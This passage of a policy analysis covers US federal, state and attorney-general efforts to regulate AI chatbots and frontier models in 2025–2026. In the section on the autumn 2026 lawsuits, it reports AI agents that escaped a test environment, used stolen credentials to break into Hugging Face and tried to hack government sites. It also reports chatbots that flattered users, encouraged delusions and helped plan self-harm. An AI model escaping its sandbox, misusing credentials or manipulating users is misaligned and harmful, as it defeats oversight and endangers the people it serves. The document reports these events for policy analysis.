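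The First Amendment also protects minors. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. Supporters of age checks can cite a June 2025 decision in which the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages. But states could already keep pornography from minors, and most conversations with an AI companion contain nothing a state could forbid a child to read.

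It is also unclear whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined to rule at that early stage that it does, and allowed most of her claims to proceed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court took up the question in that case. The GUARD Act's penalties for sexual solicitation would probably survive a challenge more easily than its ban on AI companions for minors, which would keep a 17-year-old from using even a harmless one.

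### Why attorneys general are hard to stop

State attorneys general can sue chatbot companies without a new AI law because every state already bans unfair or deceptive business practices. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, wrote about Florida's suit against OpenAI, "No law has an AI exemption." Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws.

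This makes preemption less useful to the companies. Even the 2025 moratorium made some allowance for general consumer laws. Congress could reliably stop these suits only by exempting AI companies from laws that apply to other businesses, such as car dealers and pharmacies.

Attorneys general also have their own political base. The president can't simply dismiss them, and neither can the governor in the 43 states where voters elect them. Brenna Bird of Iowa endorsed Trump before the state's 2024 caucuses, when its governor was supporting DeSantis, and she still became one of OpenAI's most active opponents. By contrast, Florida's James Uthmeier first got the job when DeSantis appointed him to fill a vacancy.

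State attorneys general can usually also sue in their own states' courts. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged dangers, Gold reported in *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children*. The case went to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A company that faces similar claims in several states can win in one and still have to defend itself in the others.

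The attorneys general had recently shown how much such suits could achieve. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram, in a deal the attorneys general valued at $17 billion. It accepted daily time limits and restrictions on nighttime use for minors, then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. The settlement came years after 42 attorneys general began their litigation against Meta in 2023.

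Not all attorneys general insist on keeping every state law. Colorado's Phil Weiser wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* that Congress could appropriately preempt state rules if the federal law was strong and let attorneys general enforce it. That would preserve his office's power to sue but not the state legislature's power to write AI laws.

### The letter and lawsuits of autumn 2026

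In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI over a wide range of issues, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). In August, Bird led 15 states, all with Republican attorneys general, in demanding answers about the breach and arguing that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

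On September 24, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development. They said the agents' behavior followed from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching its goal and can therefore teach it to take reckless measures. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists what they wanted in a federal law:

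- federal oversight of safety tests and standards, led by experts
- a government-led response to AI incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions made by experienced people free from pressure for profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no preemption of state laws, and full power for state officials to enforce the federal rules

An AI safety group could have made most of these demands. In *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison compared AI to products the government already regulates, "from aircraft to aspirin".

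Four days later, Uthmeier asked the Florida court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. He also wanted to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that Uthmeier's evidence included the Hugging Face breach and attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites. OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models, and its leaders had spoken of slowing down. Uthmeier's lawyers wrote that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

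On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They used the same outside lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan suicide or violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of making its models flattering and human-like so that users would depend on them.

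OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and other protections, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers it introduced in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the alleged incidents may predate that version. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, had tested the new version and found some of its protections did not work as intended.

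The suits also cover autonomous agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Arizona accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers by failing to secure its test environments and hiding the resulting incidents. Iowa brought a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents, and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". According to Zweifel-Keegan, the states want civil penalties, deletion of data and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards.

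Attorneys general split largely by party between the letter and the suits. Of the 24 who signed the September letter, only Oklahoma's was a Republican. Seven of the eight who sued in October were Republicans, and the eighth, Kris Mayes of Arizona, was the only person to join both efforts. The split is probably due partly to the fact that the letter asked Congress to reject the preemption Trump wanted, while a lawsuit let Republicans act against OpenAI without taking a position on federal law.

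### Effects on rules for catastrophic risk

Until the summer of 2026, child safety probably helped the deregulation coalition more than the case for rules on catastrophic risk. The coalition could meet a popular demand without accepting any limits on frontier models, as Cruz tried to do in his deal with Blackburn and Trump did in his December order. The GUARD Act would not limit the development of frontier models either.

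Hawley and Blumenthal proposed federal testing of frontier models in September 2025, a month before the GUARD Act, so child safety did not introduce them to the larger danger either. The GUARD Act, the chatbot bill, passed its committee unanimously within about six months. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI rules a year after proposing the tests. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley held a hearing on September 30, 2026, on making companies liable for attacks by their agents, a position that put him at odds with much of his party.

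The state lawsuits are better evidence that child safety also helped. The Hugging Face breach, not concern about children, made rogue agents an urgent subject. But by then Florida had already sued OpenAI, accusing it of misrepresenting its product's safety, so Uthmeier could use the breach as further evidence without waiting for a legislature to act. Within four months of suing over ChatGPT's dangers to users, especially children, he asked a judge to restrict the development of frontier models.

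Consumer law is an awkward tool for that purpose. A deception claim depends on what a company told the public, so a developer that openly warned its agents might escape would have a better defense, even though its agents would be no safer. The states' unfair-practices claims do not all depend on false statements, but a judge would still have to decide which safeguards were good enough for a frontier model. An order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google.

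OpenAI made a similar point in its reply to Florida, calling for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). The 26 attorneys general also recognized the limits of their own lawsuits, writing that they were using existing state laws against the companies but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters" (quoted in ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026).

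## State legislatures: which AI bills passed, which were weakened and which died

Congress declined twice in 2025 to override state AI laws, and Trump's December order could not cancel them. Six months later, the Associated Press found that states were increasingly passing the kind of laws he had warned them against. Companies and officials can still block or weaken a state bill by persuading a governor to veto it, a legislative leader to withhold a vote, or a sponsor to remove its strictest parts. Companies in the deregulation coalition won their biggest victory of this kind in California in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

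### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful AI models. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It would also have had to assess the model's risks, submit to outside audits and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen compliance. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

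Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that, in all, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, while the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic tasks. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

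The companies therefore got the result they wanted, although the governor did not accept their whole case. He later set aside his objection to regulating by size, since the law he signed exactly a year later also applies only to the largest models. The two bills differ much more in what they require of developers.

### What California's SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models, and they published their report in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their advice. The Senate gave the bill final approval in September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

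California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The San Francisco Public Press counted five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

Each of these companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control.

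When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report them.

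Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety plan, and the law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The state can fine the company up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish the required documents, misleads the public or breaks the plan. The fine punishes a company for breaking these duties, not for causing deaths, so it is misleading to divide the maximum by 50 deaths, as the San Francisco Public Press did to get $20,000 per life.

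### What legislators cut from SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed or reduced:

- annual independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- the maximum fine, from $10 million to $1 million
- the duties of developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million
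- the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer
- public disclosure of risk assessments for models used only inside a company
- whistleblower protection for contractors

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed the audits only in July and set the date at 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Newsom's experts had recommended outside checks of this kind, so a lack of expert support does not explain the cut.

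Legislators also narrowed the incidents that companies must report. The July version of the bill covered any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final law covers a theft only if it causes death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsoring groups, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone in full control of a model could train away its safeguards. Reporting a theft may therefore be most useful before anyone is hurt.

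The law treats a loss of control in the same way, so OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Legislators also made the bill stricter for the companies. They lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths, where it stood in July, to 50 after Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, questioned the number.

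It is unclear who obtained which cut. Wiener's spokesman said the amendments came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener's office could not tell the San Francisco Public Press who had asked for individual edits. Wiener had negotiated with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Anthropic gave technical advice and supported the bill.

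OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. California granted a small part of this request, letting developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following a federal rule that the state has approved as at least equally strict.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations and required developers to report incidents that increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It also let officials read most of what a company had redacted from its published safety plan.

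Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. She had negotiated changes with the act's sponsors, but the text she signed did not yet include them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. She signed a second bill amending the act on March 27, 2026. The amended act covers fewer developers, has lower penalties and will be enforced from January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

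New York's final RAISE Act closely resembles California's law. It uses the same computing-power threshold and, since the amendments, the same $500 million revenue threshold. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum fine fell by a factor of ten, as it had in California.

New York kept some stricter rules. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and describe their safety plans in detail. They also pay fees to fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services that enforces the law and can issue regulations, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

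The New York Law Journal (2025) attributed Hochul's changes to pressure from technology companies and other interested parties. Trump's order probably mattered less, because Hochul could have vetoed the bill if she had feared the order. Instead she signed it, which gave the administration another law to challenge. The industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, also targeted Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the Assembly.

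Illinois then adopted the most important provision that California had dropped. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier-model law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years earlier than California had planned, and the fines match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois House had approved the bill unanimously (Varona, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, 2026).

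Levi and colleagues described the Illinois law as an addition to the patchwork of state rules. Its supporters wanted the states to create a national standard, and estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The similarity of the three laws supports their case. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline as well, and an Illinois audit can examine the same safety plan that the other two states require. The contradictory regimes that Sacks warned about had not appeared in this area, although three states are a small sample.

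### White House pressure in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee

Republican legislators also introduced frontier-model bills. In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish plans for safety and child protection. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and capped penalties at $1 million, according to PPC Land's *White House moves to kill Utah's AI safety bill* (2026). A House committee approved it unanimously.

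In a February 12 letter obtained by Axios, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The letter gave no legal argument. Officials had urged Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks to drop the bill, and a source told Axios that they had not proposed any change that would make it acceptable.

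During the House debate, Fiefia said a teenager named Adam had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, then moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, Utah Public Radio (2026) reported.

The intervention seemed to contradict Sacks, who had said of state laws, "kid safety, we're going to protect", according to Model Republic. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, defended the bill as a measured one that created no new agency and gave private citizens no right to sue. The White House could reply that HB 286 was mainly a frontier-model bill with child protection attached. Utah's separate bill on companion chatbots continued to advance, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill*.

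Nebraska's LB 1083 and Tennessee's SB 2171, both sponsored by Republicans, originally resembled the California and New York laws. Axios reported in April that the sponsors limited both bills to chatbots after White House officials spoke to legislators in each state. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee that he had changed his bill "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. He said it no longer regulated companies merely for developing frontier models.

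The White House tolerated rules on chatbots but opposed rules on frontier models, even when they required little beyond disclosure. Some sponsors of frontier bills were Republicans in states that Trump had carried easily, so they had more to lose from his opposition than Wiener or Bores did.

### Why DeSantis's bill failed in Florida

Governor Ron DeSantis had argued in 2025 that Florida should write its own AI rules, and asked the legislature for an "AI Bill of Rights". The bill, SB 482, would have barred minors from using companion chatbots without a parent's consent and let parents see their children's conversations, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026* (2026). It would also have required companies to tell users when they were dealing with AI, restricted some uses of AI-generated likenesses and limited state contracts with certain AI vendors, according to Florida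 State University College of Law's *AI Governance*.

The Florida Senate passed bill S0482 by 35 votes to 2 on March 4, 2026. The House never voted on it, and it died when the session ended on March 13, according to LegiScan's *FL S0482* (2026).

On April 28, DeSantis tried again in a special session he had called mainly to redraw the state's congressional districts. The Senate approved the bill 37 to 1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*), but the House refused again. DeSantis accused House Republicans of siding with the "Big Tech cartel" (Miami Herald, 2026).

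Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the House, made the decision. According to an earlier Miami Herald article, he said he agreed with the White House that the federal government should regulate AI. This went further than Trump's order, which had exempted child safety from the preemption bill. Child safety was the main subject of SB 482.

Perez also gave his own reason, saying he had "massive concerns" about Florida's ability to regulate any technology (Hughes, 2026, *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House*). He had other disputes with DeSantis too. In the same special session, the House rejected the governor's bill to expand exemptions from school vaccination, according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). Perez might therefore have blocked the AI bill without any encouragement from Washington.

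Two months later, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI under existing law, which did not require a vote in Perez's House.

### Colorado's retreat on algorithmic discrimination

Unlike the frontier-model bills, Colorado's 2024 AI law targeted AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, health care or a place in school. Companies had to assess the effects of their systems, let people appeal decisions and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

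Jared Polis, the Democratic governor, signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they postponed the law to June 30, 2026. A working group that Polis had convened then proposed replacing it, according to DU-CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026).

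The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's AI law late in the dispute. Three days later, in April 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

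Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement for the state's AI Act on May 14, 2026. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). From January 2027, when an automated tool "materially" influences an important decision, companies will mainly have to keep records, notify consumers and respect certain consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

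Democrats led the effort to weaken Colorado's AI law. The Democratic leaders of both chambers sponsored the bill, which had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Businesses had criticized the original law since 2024, and Polis had asked for changes eight months before Trump took office. The lawsuit and the June deadline probably helped end two years of stalemate, but the demand for a weaker law came from within Colorado.

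The law also lacked the conservative support that had protected state rules on children and deepfakes in Congress.

### Who caused the defeats and the cuts

| Bill | Party in control | Subject | Federal pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Democratic | Safeguards for frontier models | No White House campaign | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Democratic | Frontier-model disclosure | Attempts at preemption in Congress | Enacted after cuts |
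| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Democratic | Frontier-model disclosure | Preemption attempts and Trump's order | Enacted, then narrowed |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Democratic | Disclosure and audits | Trump's order | Enacted with audits |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Republican | Frontier-model disclosure and child safety | White House letter and calls | Died without a final vote |
| Nebraska LB 1083 (2026) | Republican | Frontier-model disclosure | White House talks with legislators | Narrowed to chatbots |
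| Tennessee SB 2171 (2026) | Republican | Frontier-model disclosure and child safety | White House talks with legislators | Narrowed to chatbots |
| Florida SB 482 (2026) | Republican | Chatbots and consumer rights | Speaker cited White House position | Died in the House |
| Colorado 2024 AI law | Democratic | Algorithmic discrimination | Trump's order and a lawsuit | Delayed, then replaced |

Of the three bills that failed outright, only Utah's failure can be traced to the White House with much confidence. The bill had unanimous support in committee, and Republican leaders set it aside soon after White House staff condemned it. Newsom's veto in California followed a fight among Californians and AI companies, and Perez had his own reasons for opposing Florida's bill.

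Several governors and sponsors also weakened bills. The industry won large cuts from Democrats in California and New York who still wanted a law, and the White House won cuts from Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee who did not want to cross Trump. California and New York still regulate frontier developers, but the amended Nebraska and Tennessee bills cover those developers only if they offer chatbots.

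The resistance helped the Democratic states mainly by stopping preemption in Congress. The defense bill threatened them more than the July 2025 moratorium, which they could have avoided by refusing broadband money.

In the statehouses, conservative populists had much less to do with the frontier-model laws. SB 53's registered supporters were mostly AI safety groups, labor unions and consumer advocates. In Utah and Florida, Republicans who shared the populists' concerns wrote popular bills but could not get a final vote in either state's House.

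### How many AI laws the states enacted in 2026

Deterred bills are harder to count than defeated ones, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to introduce. The best available evidence is a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by the center's director (Brennen 2026), found that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. States had also enacted 28 laws on data centers, one more than a year earlier.

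The number of states enacting AI laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed. Only 46 states hold regular sessions in 2026, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota meet only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four states of the ten-state drop. Ten other states without a new AI law, including California, were still in session on July 1.

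These totals depend on what each tracker includes. The center recorded 159 AI laws for all of 2025, while MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted just over 100, so comparing one tracker's figures over time is safer than comparing two trackers.

Broadband awards offer no clear evidence that Trump's threat to withhold the money deterred states from passing AI laws. States without a new AI law had been awarded an average of $921 million, against $742 million for the others, but they included California, which had one of the largest awards. Brennen expected the averages to move much closer once California acted. He also found no simple pattern by party. About 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control.

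The subjects of state AI laws changed more from 2025 to 2026 than the number of laws passed. Fourteen states, eight of them under full Republican control, enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026. Only California and New York did so in 2025. Idaho, for example, passed a law on conversational AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). Iowa restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Nebraska limited the use of AI in dynamic pricing.

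Trump's order exempted child safety and most data center rules, which may have encouraged this shift. But the deaths of teenagers and rising electricity bills would have drawn legislators to both subjects anyway. The Republican chatbot laws show that the order did not stop Republican states from regulating AI, but they are weaker evidence of defiance because the order largely exempted such laws.

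Frontier-model rules are a better test of deterrence, because the White House openly opposed them. Apart from Illinois, only Connecticut enacted any part of the California and New York approach in the first half of 2026, and it adopted only the whistleblower protections. No Republican-controlled state had passed a frontier-model law by July, although Republicans in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee had introduced bills.

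## Bills in Congress in 2026: a federal standard in exchange for state powers

Both attempts at preemption in 2025 would have suspended state AI laws before Congress had written federal rules to replace them. After those defeats, supporters of preemption offered new federal duties for AI companies in exchange for limits on the states' powers. An ordinary bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and few Democrats would give up state laws without something in return. The argument in 2026 was therefore about how much federal regulation would be enough and how many state laws it should replace.

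### The White House recommendation and Blackburn's draft

In December 2025, Trump ordered Sacks and Kratsios to recommend a federal law. On March 20, 2026, six days before Sacks left his post, the White House published the resulting "National Policy Framework", meant to guide Congress toward a single national approach, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported.

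The clearest protections the White House framework offered in return were for children, including age checks, limits on data collection and tools for parents (Reed Smith, *Decoding the 2026 White House AI blueprint*). Crossan, Franco and Serafino list its other priorities as community protections, free speech, innovation and workforce readiness, and note that it warns Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability (*White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Their list does not include catastrophic risk from frontier models, which California and New York had already regulated, so a senator who cared about that risk would have gained very little from the exchange.

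Marsha Blackburn had published her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, two days earlier. The law firm Alston & Bird found that it generally followed the White House's priorities but differed on copyright, the liability of AI developers, and Section 230, which protects online platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts. Blackburn proposed to repeal Section 230. On copyright, the White House wanted the courts to decide whether companies may train models on protected works without permission.

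Alston & Bird did not list preemption among the notable differences, which suggests that Blackburn's draft would also override at least some state laws. That would fit her position in 2025, when she did not object to a national rule in principle.

### What the Great American AI Act would require

The most detailed offer came from the House. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Jay Obernolte, who had promoted the moratorium in 2025, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill before he persuaded Lori Trahan. Trahan said she was moved by the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. On June 4, the two released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, with two more members from each party. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy "can only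 be built to last if it's written by both parties".

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) borrows heavily from the state laws it would replace. It uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. Each large developer would have to publish and follow a plan for managing such risks, and every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new model.

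The draft is stricter than the state laws in several places. A developer would have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control within 15 days even if nobody was hurt, which California does not require. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as in California, but it would apply to each day the violation continued, so a company that went a month without publishing its plan could owe about $30 million.

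Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor twice a year. Illinois requires one audit a year, but Bullock thinks its system may weaken over time, because companies choose and pay their auditors and will tend to prefer lenient ones. Under the draft, auditors would need a license from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. CAISI would have to find that an auditor was independent of the AI industry, and revoke its license if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

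The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, a judgment California leaves to the company. Under the draft, precautions would be good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This is a real standard, but it could be a permissive one. Suppose an auditor saw a 1 percent chance that a model would cause $100 billion in damage. The expected loss would be $1 billion, and the developer of a popular model could easily claim greater benefits.

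CAISI could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor or hand over its records, but Bullock found it unclear whether the company would have to act on the auditor's advice. The draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proved willful misconduct, so a careless auditor could lose its license but would not have to compensate victims.

Much would depend on how well the Commerce Department carried out the draft's provisions. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times its current $15 million, and let the department set minimum standards for what companies publish. Bullock cites xAI, which satisfies California's law with a brief, general safety plan. Under the draft, the department could demand a better one, which California has no realistic way to do. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest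 in AI safety and spent the previous summer promoting the moratorium.

The new duties would also be short-lived. Companies would have a year to publish their first safety plans, and the section requiring them would expire three years after the law passed unless Congress renewed it, so the plans would be compulsory for at most two years.

### The three-year bar on state laws

For the same three years, the draft would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. This preemption is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which also covered the use of AI.

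Congresswoman Lori Trahan defended the exchange in her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). She wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois by applying their protections nationwide. It would also override California's law on summaries of training data and part of its law on watermarks. States could still regulate AI products after their release, and general laws on civil rights, labor, privacy and product liability would remain in force. The three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject.

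Roll Call observed that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. In either case, California could no longer enforce or strengthen SB 53. In return, state attorneys general, including California's, could choose to receive the companies' confidential reports and sue under the federal law. Trahan's office argued that this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

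The draft's text weakens that argument. If the US attorney general sued a company, no state could bring its own case over the same violations, and any existing state case would be paused until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue it first, then pursue the case slowly or settle it cheaply. This may be unlikely, but the Justice Department had intervened on xAI's side against Colorado six weeks before the draft came out.

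AI safety groups objected mainly that the bar would also stop laws states had not yet written. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former Democratic congressman, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by today's state laws into a federal maximum. His group had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, against preemption days before the release. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

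Bullock, who had helped write the analysis that undermined the Blackburn–Cruz deal, was more sympathetic. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He was concerned about the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption law uses. He expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its text. The Supreme Court did so when it struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way that only federal law may.

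The same reasoning could apply to many child-safety laws. A state might forbid companies from offering a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law appears to regulate a product, but if a company could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as regulating development. Bullock thought laws such as Idaho's on conversational AI might be invalidated this way, and that Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material almost certainly would be. Trahan's office would answer that laws on released products would remain valid. Bullock pointed out that if the sponsors intended this, they could say so more clearly and win over many of their critics.

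House Democrats were divided. Their commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and Bullock asked in reply which other bill did. Labor and industry groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft has a long section on the workforce, but most of it concerns education, data, forecasts and studies. These provisions would help the government measure the mass unemployment Bannon fears but would do little else to address it.

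### The narrower bill of July 2026

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six members introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which meets many of the objections and covers only the most advanced models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a bar on state rules in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. The bill expressly preserves state laws that protect minors.

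That was close to the one-for-one exchange Bullock had asked for, in which Congress would replace state rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones and leave other state laws alone.

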